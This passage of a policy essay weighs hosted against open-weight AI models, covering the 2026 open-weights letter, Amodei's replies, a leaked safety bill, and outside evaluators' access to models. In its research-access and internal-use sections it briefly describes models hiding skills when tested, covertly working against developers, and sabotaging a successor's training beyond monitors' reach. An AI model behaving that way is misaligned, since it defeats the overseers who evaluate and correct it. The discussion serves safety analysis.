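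The power to withdraw a hosted model is useful in an emergency but dangerous in the wrong hands, and hosting cannot provide the benefit without the risk. Whether someone worries more about this power or about criminals with a downloaded model depends on whether they trust the developer and the government.

Publishing weights spreads out only some of the power, though. The developer still decides whether to publish its next model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world, and the model is too big to run on most organisations' own computers. Most of its users would have to rent computers from a cloud company, and a handful of firms dominate that business too.

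### Bootleggers and Baptists

The argument about competitors concerns laws that bind every developer, not just one company's choices about its own models. David Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies turn the rules to their advantage. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), they fear that safety rules could entrench those companies by making it harder for others to release models.

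This could happen in two ways. The simpler one is cost. Suppose a law requires a $5 million safety evaluation for each new model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about 40 minutes, while a startup with $20 million in annual revenue needs three months. An exemption for small companies or weak models would solve most of this problem.

The other problem is harder to solve. Suppose the law instead requires developers to monitor their users and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Even if the law never mentions weights, only developers who host their models can comply, so it would keep out open-weight developers no matter how much money they had.

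In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked on regulation in the US government, described how such rules come about. His example was the laws in parts of the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. Yandle argued that a regulation is most likely to pass and survive when it has both kinds of supporter. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers will work to keep it because they have money at stake.

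Bootleggers can also influence the form of a rule. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to switch. The air did need cleaning, but a simple limit on emissions would often have done it more cheaply.

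The investor Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want from such alliances. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in such startups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral.

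Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, but it leaves open whether the rule is a good one, and the Baptists might have been right about drink. His two groups were also different people, so an observer could tell them apart by who made money, whereas Anthropic could belong to both groups at once. And a company needs no coalition to keep its own weights private, so the theory is more useful for judging what Anthropic asks governments to do than for explaining why it hosts Claude.

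### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July, set off the largest dispute so far about what governments should do. On 20 July, news reports said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered a version of the ban that would have put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, requiring American companies to get a licence to use their models. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign companies that distilled American models.

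Three days later, 25 companies and organisations published the letter. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders. The other initial signatories included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control a model after publishing it. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix problems. They asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They did not name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish, so it is hard to tell what restriction they would consider timely.

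The best-known companies that did not sign the letter were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three would gain most from a crackdown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's.

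The clear division lasted about a day. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google signed the same weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, which backs Anthropic. Anthropic is not on the full list of signatories on Microsoft's web page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

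Sacks and others treated Anthropic's refusal to sign as proof that it wanted to suppress its competitors. But OpenAI and Google gave up almost nothing by signing, since the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Three days before OpenAI signed, Axios had described it and Anthropic as united against open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that Anthropic was left alone defending a business model that all three companies still depended on.

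A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed the letter too and kept hosting its best models as before. Anthropic's refusal brought it a week of bad publicity a few months before it sold shares. That is some evidence that it really disagreed with the letter, although it may also have wanted to stay free to lobby.

### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said he most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model itself would be badly aligned, meaning it would pursue goals its makers did not intend.

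Amodei thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear. The Chinese army could use a model that nobody outside China had ever seen, and people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He proposed three other measures:

- **Chips:** the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
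- **Distillation:** it should deter companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.
- **Testing:** developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The signatories drew their evidence mainly from cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, so that evidence doesn't resolve his concern.

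Amodei's statement is evidence against the accusation that prompted it. If the government had banned Chinese models, DoorDash and Airbnb would have had to replace them, perhaps with Claude. A company that wanted protection from cheap competitors would have preferred that ban to anything else the government was considering. But the evidence isn't very strong, because Amodei was answering critics when most of the industry already opposed a ban. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories by then. Two of his measures would also hold back the same Chinese competitors at an earlier stage.

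### Whether the three measures amount to a ban

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, was unpersuaded. The headline of his reply to Amodei included the words "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good" (Masnick, 2026). He argued that the best open-weight models come from China, so anything that makes Chinese models worse will make open-weight models worse. He also argued that if the American market were restricted, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models, much as a large part of the internet came to run on the free operating system Linux.

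Limits on chips would slow Chinese developers, but unlike a ban, they would leave existing models available and would not stop an American company from publishing a better one. The letter's signatories presumably hope an American company will do so.

Masnick's view of distillation weakens his own argument. He thinks the government has exaggerated how much Moonshot gained from Fable 5, and that distilled models are likely to be weaker than the originals and well behind them. If so, stopping distillation would make open-weight models only a little worse. Amodei thinks distillation matters a great deal and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. Masnick's headline is therefore more accurate if Amodei's view of distillation is correct than if Masnick's is.

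Masnick also accuses AI companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's writing, and notes that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. That weakens any moral claim Anthropic makes to its models' answers, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

Mandatory testing comes closest to a ban on open weights, at least for the most capable models. Suppose a tester finds that two equally capable models, one hosted and one open-weight, can both help someone make a biological weapon. The hosted model's developer can add a classifier and pass the test, but the open-weight model's developer can't, because users could run the model without it.

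Amodei did not want to assume the result of such tests, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer. Until such methods work reliably, any open-weight model with the most dangerous abilities would probably fail a serious test. The advocates are right that this would help companies that host their models, but if the danger is real, failing dangerous models is also the purpose of the test. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the models are and who tests them, and a bootlegger would have the most influence over the choice of tester.

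Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed the statement, found Anthropic's cybersecurity worries credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies. It recommended that regulation focus on what a model can do and on enforceable controls, rather than on openness alone. Amodei could agree with nearly all of this, but the recommendation doesn't settle the dispute, because controls on a hosted model will nearly always be easier to enforce than controls on an open-weight one.

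### The leaked safety bill

Safety advocates complained that the draft bill Politico published in October was too weak. If Anthropic mainly wanted to shut out competitors, one would expect it to ask Congress for strict rules.

The draft would have required outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them, according to Hashim. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. To block a model, the department would have needed to convince a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft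 did not also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Anthropic had publicly asked for more than this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The longer framework behind it, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), listed licensing evaluators among the tasks Congress might take over from the states.

Hashim and the other critics said little about open weights, but some of these provisions would have worked differently for a developer that publishes its models. An evaluator could assess an open-weight model before release, but could not count on any safeguard that a user can remove. The framework also calls for frontier developers to protect their weights from theft and report distillation attacks. An open-weight developer would need to protect a model's weights only until it published them, and would have no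 reason to report distillation of a model that anyone can download.

The power to block a model would have differed most between hosted and open-weight models. A court that took two months to decide could still have shut down a hosted model, but copies of an open-weight model would have spread worldwide by then. A slow and demanding procedure would therefore have protected open-weight developers at least as well as it protected Anthropic.

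An Anthropic spokesperson first said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino later said that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He agreed that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

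Cimino had compared the court procedure to the rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem. He replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thought the draft looked like a choice to put Anthropic's business interests first.

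He may be right about the business interests, but open-weight advocates usually have different ones in mind. A company that wanted rules to protect it from Kimi K3 would want models to be easy to block. Anthropic's draft made blocking hard, which suits a company that had recently lost its own best product to a government order. The draft therefore supports the general suspicion that money influences Anthropic's policy proposals, but weakens the particular claim that the company uses safety rules to keep competitors out.

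### What the supporters of open weights sell

The same suspicion applies to the companies on the open-weight side. Most of the prominent ones make money from open-weight models in some way, even if they don't charge for the models themselves.

| Supporter | Main business | What it gains from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More companies that need chips to run models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing, among much else | Fees for running models they did not pay to train |
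| Hugging Face | Services for people who share and use models | More models and more users |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | Computer security | Cheap models to build on, and customers worried about better-armed attackers |
| DoorDash | Deliveries | Lower bills for AI |
| Alibaba and Moonshot | Cloud computing and hosted models | Users abroad who might not otherwise try a Chinese model |

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls giving away weights a case of "commoditizing a complement", which means making one product cheap so that people buy more of another. In the earlier invented example, a customer pays $10 for a million tokens from a hosted model, and $2 of that goes to chips, electricity and other running costs. If the developer publishes the weights and the price falls to $2.50, the same $10 buys four million tokens and $8 goes to running costs. The developer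 loses most of its margin, and Nvidia sells a lot more chips.

Nvidia also benefits from hosting, because companies like Anthropic use the money they earn from it to buy enormous numbers of chips. But Nvidia has another reason to disagree with Amodei, since his first proposal would stop it from selling its best chips to China.

Eight of the eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, eventually signed the letter. Although they had used Mythos and seen what it could do, their signatures do not show that the people who know the danger best still favour openness. The letter didn't ask anyone to publish a model like Mythos, and security companies will find customers whether or not attackers have such a model.

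Chinese developers have a commercial reason to publish too. Masnick thinks they have recognised that openness may be the best way to win users from the American companies. If a generation of programmers builds on Qwen or Kimi, the companies behind those models become hard to avoid. Most also sell hosted access, so some users who start with the free weights will end up paying. The weights are just as useful to Airbnb whatever the motive, but a commercial motive suggests that Chinese developers may stop publishing once they have enough users.

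Meta's safety argument for open models also coincided with its commercial interests. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also explained that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving away Meta's Llama models did not undercut its revenue. And he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps.

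A year later Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company has since moved towards closed models. By then Meta was also spending far more on AI and had more reason to want a return, so its change of course is as ambiguous as OpenAI's between 2019 and 2023. It was not a complete reversal, because Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that Meta might not publish a model if doing so became irresponsible. Meta still signed the July letter on the first day.

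If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, Nvidia's case for open weights would fail along with Anthropic's case against them. But the number of signatories is poor evidence that open weights make people safer, because many of the 270 had something to gain from open weights and might have signed either way. Having financial interests on both sides doesn't make the two sides equally right. Whether a powerful model helps attackers more than defenders is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on either company's profits.

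## How safety researchers read the coincidence

Open-weight advocates are mostly suspicious of hosting because it makes money. People whose main worry is dangerous AI are more divided. Some are glad that hosting is profitable, while some expect that the profit motive will lead companies to keep up only the parts of it that cost little. Others think hosting hinders their research or fails to address the largest risks.

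### A safeguard that pays for itself

On this view, the overlap between safety and profit is good luck. It gives the company a financial reason to keep a dangerous model's weights away from criminals, and that reason will outlast any particular chief executive. If a company spends $50 million a year on a safety measure that brings in no revenue, the finance director will want to cut it in a bad year. Nobody will suggest cutting hosting, because it is how the company gets paid.

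Amodei comes closest to this view, though he argues for safety practices in general, not hosting in particular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Anthropic's record gives the view some support. The company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, which could have cost it a lot of money, but it has kept Claude's weights private. The drawback is that a profitable safeguard can last too long, because hardly anyone at the company has a reason to end the restriction once a model is no longer dangerous.

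### The parts that don't pay

A developer can earn all the profits of hosting while screening almost nothing, as Moonshot came close to doing with Kimi K3 before it published the weights. Strict screening, slow releases and turning customers away reduce sales. So a developer seeking profit may keep the weights private but gradually abandon most of the practices that make hosting safe.

Amodei concedes part of this in his September essay, which warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also wants AI companies to stay legally liable for the harm they cause, but doubts that liability alone is enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

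If this reading is right, the costly parts of hosting should loosen first when customers complain. Anthropic loosened Fable's data retention by exempting some businesses before the replacement system was ready. Fable's narrower biology filter is more ambiguous evidence, because a better classifier can block fewer harmless questions while blocking just as many dangerous ones. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies remains, even though it has cost several hundred million dollars.

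That record is mixed, and it comes from a company that publishes more than most. If a developer quietly relaxed a classifier, outsiders would find little evidence of the change.

More recently, Anthropic delayed training its next model, which counts against the pessimists. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

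Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, especially since the shares had been falling the week before, but slowing down may not always be expensive. In September, Albergotti (2026) had suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, this kind of caution is more likely to last than it appears, but it is also weaker evidence of good motives.

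### What outside researchers need

A third group objects to how developers host their models. Outsiders have to study a model to find out whether it is safe, but a developer that keeps the weights private decides how closely they can study it.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they need. They sorted it into five kinds:

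- **Sampling:** sending the model prompts and reading its answers, ideally with the probability it gave to each possible next token.
- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further.
- **Inspecting:** looking at the weights and at the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer.
- **Modifying:** changing those numbers to see what happens.
- **Background information:** the training data, the model's design, copies saved during training, and related models of different sizes.

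Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is hiding its skill at hacking. If she can only sample its outputs, she can ask it to hack something and record that it does badly. If she can fine-tune it, she can give it a little practice and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the skill. If she can inspect and modify its internals, she might find a pattern that appears only when the model is being tested, and switch it off. With the training data, she could check whether the model had memorised the answers.

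Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many of the safety tests of 2023, but researchers doubted that this would last. Some had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable models, which they couldn't examine properly. Others could run an experiment but not explain the result, because they didn't know how the developer had built the model. Limited access most hindered research into how models work internally, which often requires both inspecting and modifying the model.

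An open-weight model allows nearly all of this except the background information, and a researcher can often use one that is a few months behind. That is little help to someone studying a behaviour that appears only in frontier models.

Bucknall and Trager's "research API", a hosted service with more functions than customers get, is an alternative to publishing the weights. Trusted researchers could see token probabilities, fine-tune the model, compare related models and learn how the developer trained them. They could also keep using an old version after its replacement, so that other people could repeat their experiments. Some of this would also help a distiller. Token probabilities, for example, carry much more information than the answer alone. Developers therefore have reason to check who the researchers are, but that risk only weakly supports refusing them all.

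Researchers can also get into trouble for testing without permission. A developer may close the account of someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison, even if they are only checking whether it will answer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. A poisoner could pose as a researcher, so a developer would need someone, such as a university, to vouch for each researcher.

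Stephen Casper and colleagues made a similar case for professional auditors in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors who can only prompt a model and read its answers will miss problems, so they should also get access to its internals and to documents about how the developer built and tested it.

Researcher access is a fairly good measure of how far a company has designed its hosting for safety. This access brings in almost no revenue, and hosting lets a company offer it without giving the weights away. A company that cared only about protecting its profits would offer as little as it could get away with.

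### What access developers gave in 2026

By this measure, the leading companies improved considerably in the autumn of 2026, at least for a few chosen organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact confidential information.

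On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could covertly work against their developer. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

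Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data and copies of the model saved during training. That goes well beyond the research API that Bucknall and Trager had in mind.

The conditions are stricter than they first appear, though. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

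METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Withholding the evidence because it could help others speed up AI development serves safety and profit equally well, as a ban on distillation does. People who think AI is moving too fast have reason to oppose publication, and so do Anthropic's shareholders, since competitors could use the evidence. A narrower rule would let METR share it with evaluators and officials who don't develop models.

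Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a best estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

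*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR was still independent enough to publish a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic's own, which partly answers Gyges. But Gyges' point about authority stands, because METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

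Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that financial auditors check company accounts against settled rules, but no such rules exist for measuring whether a model might escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop them if other researchers have to rely on judgments they can't examine. Giving access to a few evaluators, however honest, doesn't solve that problem, because others still can't check their reasoning against the evidence. The agreements also leave out university researchers whose projects need more than an ordinary customer's account.

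### The model inside the company

Hosting puts logins, classifiers and bans between a model and the public, but none of them limits how the developer uses the model. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos widely six weeks before any Glasswing partner was announced, and fifteen weeks before the public could buy Fable.

Some safety researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Some of this is routine, such as having a model write code that filters training data. At the extreme, a model could build its successor, and that successor could build the next, without any person understanding what had changed. If one model had bad goals, it might pass them on. People who consider this the largest risk think the debate over customers' access leaves out most of the danger.

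The internal share of AI use is also growing. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes figures that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took from a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. By the letter's estimate, training, experiments and this internal use together take more than 70% of the company's computing.

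In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal requirement that a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model wait before using it to improve the abilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. He also said the government should be able to block dangerous training and internal use, as well as public releases. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own.

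In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) tried to estimate how much time such measures would gain. He used a model from his group, the AI Futures Project, of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. He estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout.

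By contrast, the six-week delay in pretraining would slow progress by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and Lifland suspects the two-to-three-day figure is a little low. Even so, the most eye-catching sacrifice seems to have slowed progress the least. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

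Two days after the essay appeared, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed an amendment under which the clock would start only when the public can use the model and would run for at least 90 days. For Mythos, a 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May if the clock had started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. Under Patel's rule, the clock would have started on 9 June, when the public could use Fable, and the wait would have ended on 7 September.

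Patel's central argument is that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. He says a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model shouldn't trust them to supervise that model while it builds something stronger. He compares withholding a model from the public but using it to build a successor to keeping a dangerous pit bull away from the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

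He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes. A public release requires classifiers, legal work and training for tasks such as designing slides, all of which slow down research. As models start to replace workers, new releases may also provoke voters and governments. A company may also expect to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling this year's model. At some point it could decide to stop releasing its best models, even as hosted services, and the public would not know what was coming.

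The pit bull comparison works if the danger comes from the model, but less well if it comes from the people using it. A model that helps anyone who asks to design a virus would be terrible to sell, but it may be fairly safe among employees who don't want to design one. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon would also miss a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. That is a good argument about monitoring, but it doesn't show that every model unfit for the public is unfit for research.

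AdamYedidia found the essay persuasive overall but doubted that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. This doubt seems right, because ordinary customer requests, such as help with spreadsheets, give a model little opportunity to tamper with another model's training.

Patel's rule would also give companies a reason to hurry. Each week that Anthropic spent on better safeguards, or on letting defenders use Mythos first, would delay its own research by a week. Patel says companies should take the time they need to build safeguards, but a company in a race would still feel pressure to release sooner. Someone else would need the power to stop a release that came too early.

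Patel would allow public models to refuse to help with frontier AI research, as Fable does. Howard had complained that Anthropic exempts itself from that limit. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would also have to go without the model for the first 90 days, so the limit would do much less to increase its lead, an advantage Patel doesn't dwell on.

### Whether hosting profits speed up AI

Hosting may add to the risk inside the company, because profits from it fund the research. Anthropic spends almost 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the investor letter is right that more than 70% of its computing goes to its own work, roughly 40 cents of each dollar goes towards building the next model or using the current one internally.

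Dean Ball has claimed that open-weight models slow investment in AI. In the earlier pricing example, the developer earned back the cost of training within a year only if it kept the weights private. An investor who expected it to publish them would not have paid for the training. Strong open-weight rivals also make investing in a private model less attractive, though to a lesser degree. Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly would then have a reason to welcome open-weight models. This would create a conflict for Amodei, who wants both slower development and private weights.

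One objection is that the effect is hard to find. Open-weight models came within a few months of the frontier in 2026, and Anthropic still committed to spending about $895 billion. It might have committed even more without the competition, but any slowdown was small.

Competition could also have the opposite effect. If rivals match a model's abilities within months, its developer has to produce a better one sooner to keep charging a high price. Anthropic warns of roughly this situation in its prospectus.

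A company with a comfortable lead can also take the time to be careful. Anthropic could delay pretraining by six weeks partly because it was not about to run out of customers. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence over everyone else's safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also has a downside, because it accelerates the field.

Finally, published weights help other developers catch up, as Moonshot's helped Anysphere. If open weights slow the leaders and speed up the followers, more companies end up near the frontier, and any agreement to slow down has to include all of them.

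Hosting profits probably speed up the most advanced research, because that research is expensive and needs funding. But publishing weights is an unreliable way to slow it down. A waiting period slows it more directly, without giving criminals a copy of the model.

### Between open and hosted

Several proposals would give outsiders more than hosted access without publishing everything. Özcan and colleagues recommend deciding how open each model should be based on a rigorous assessment of risk "rather than ideology or commercial pressure". Developers would release the weights of harmless models and restrict dangerous ones until they had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. This proposal needs a common standard, and Özcan and colleagues found none in 2025. Without one, a company can publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release.

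Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, thinks the usual choice between open and closed leaves out how easy a model is to use. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, a hosted service anyone can use. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was open-weight, but many people couldn't afford to run it, which kept out some researchers and presumably some criminals. So a hosted model with weak screening can reach a larger number of dangerous people than a very large open-weight one. But size offers less protection as computing gets cheaper, and it never did much to stop a well-funded attacker.

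Another possibility is to give the weights only to vetted researchers. This would meet nearly every need that Bucknall and Trager identified, apart from the background information. The trouble is that each copy is another thing to steal. If 20 universities each had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 18%. (These numbers are invented, but a university is unlikely to guard a file as well as a company whose business depends on it.)

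Letting researchers study the weights on the developer's own machines is safer than giving them a copy, and they can still inspect and modify the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this with their evaluators. The arrangement takes up the developer's staff time and computing power, and limits how many people can take part.

The right access arrangement could change as a model ages. Researchers could study the newest models on the developer's premises or through a research API. Once an open-weight model matched one of the developer's older models, the developer could send the older model's weights to universities, since a thief would gain little that wasn't already free to download. Researchers could then test the most serious safety objection to publishing those weights, which is that they might help someone attack the developer's current models.
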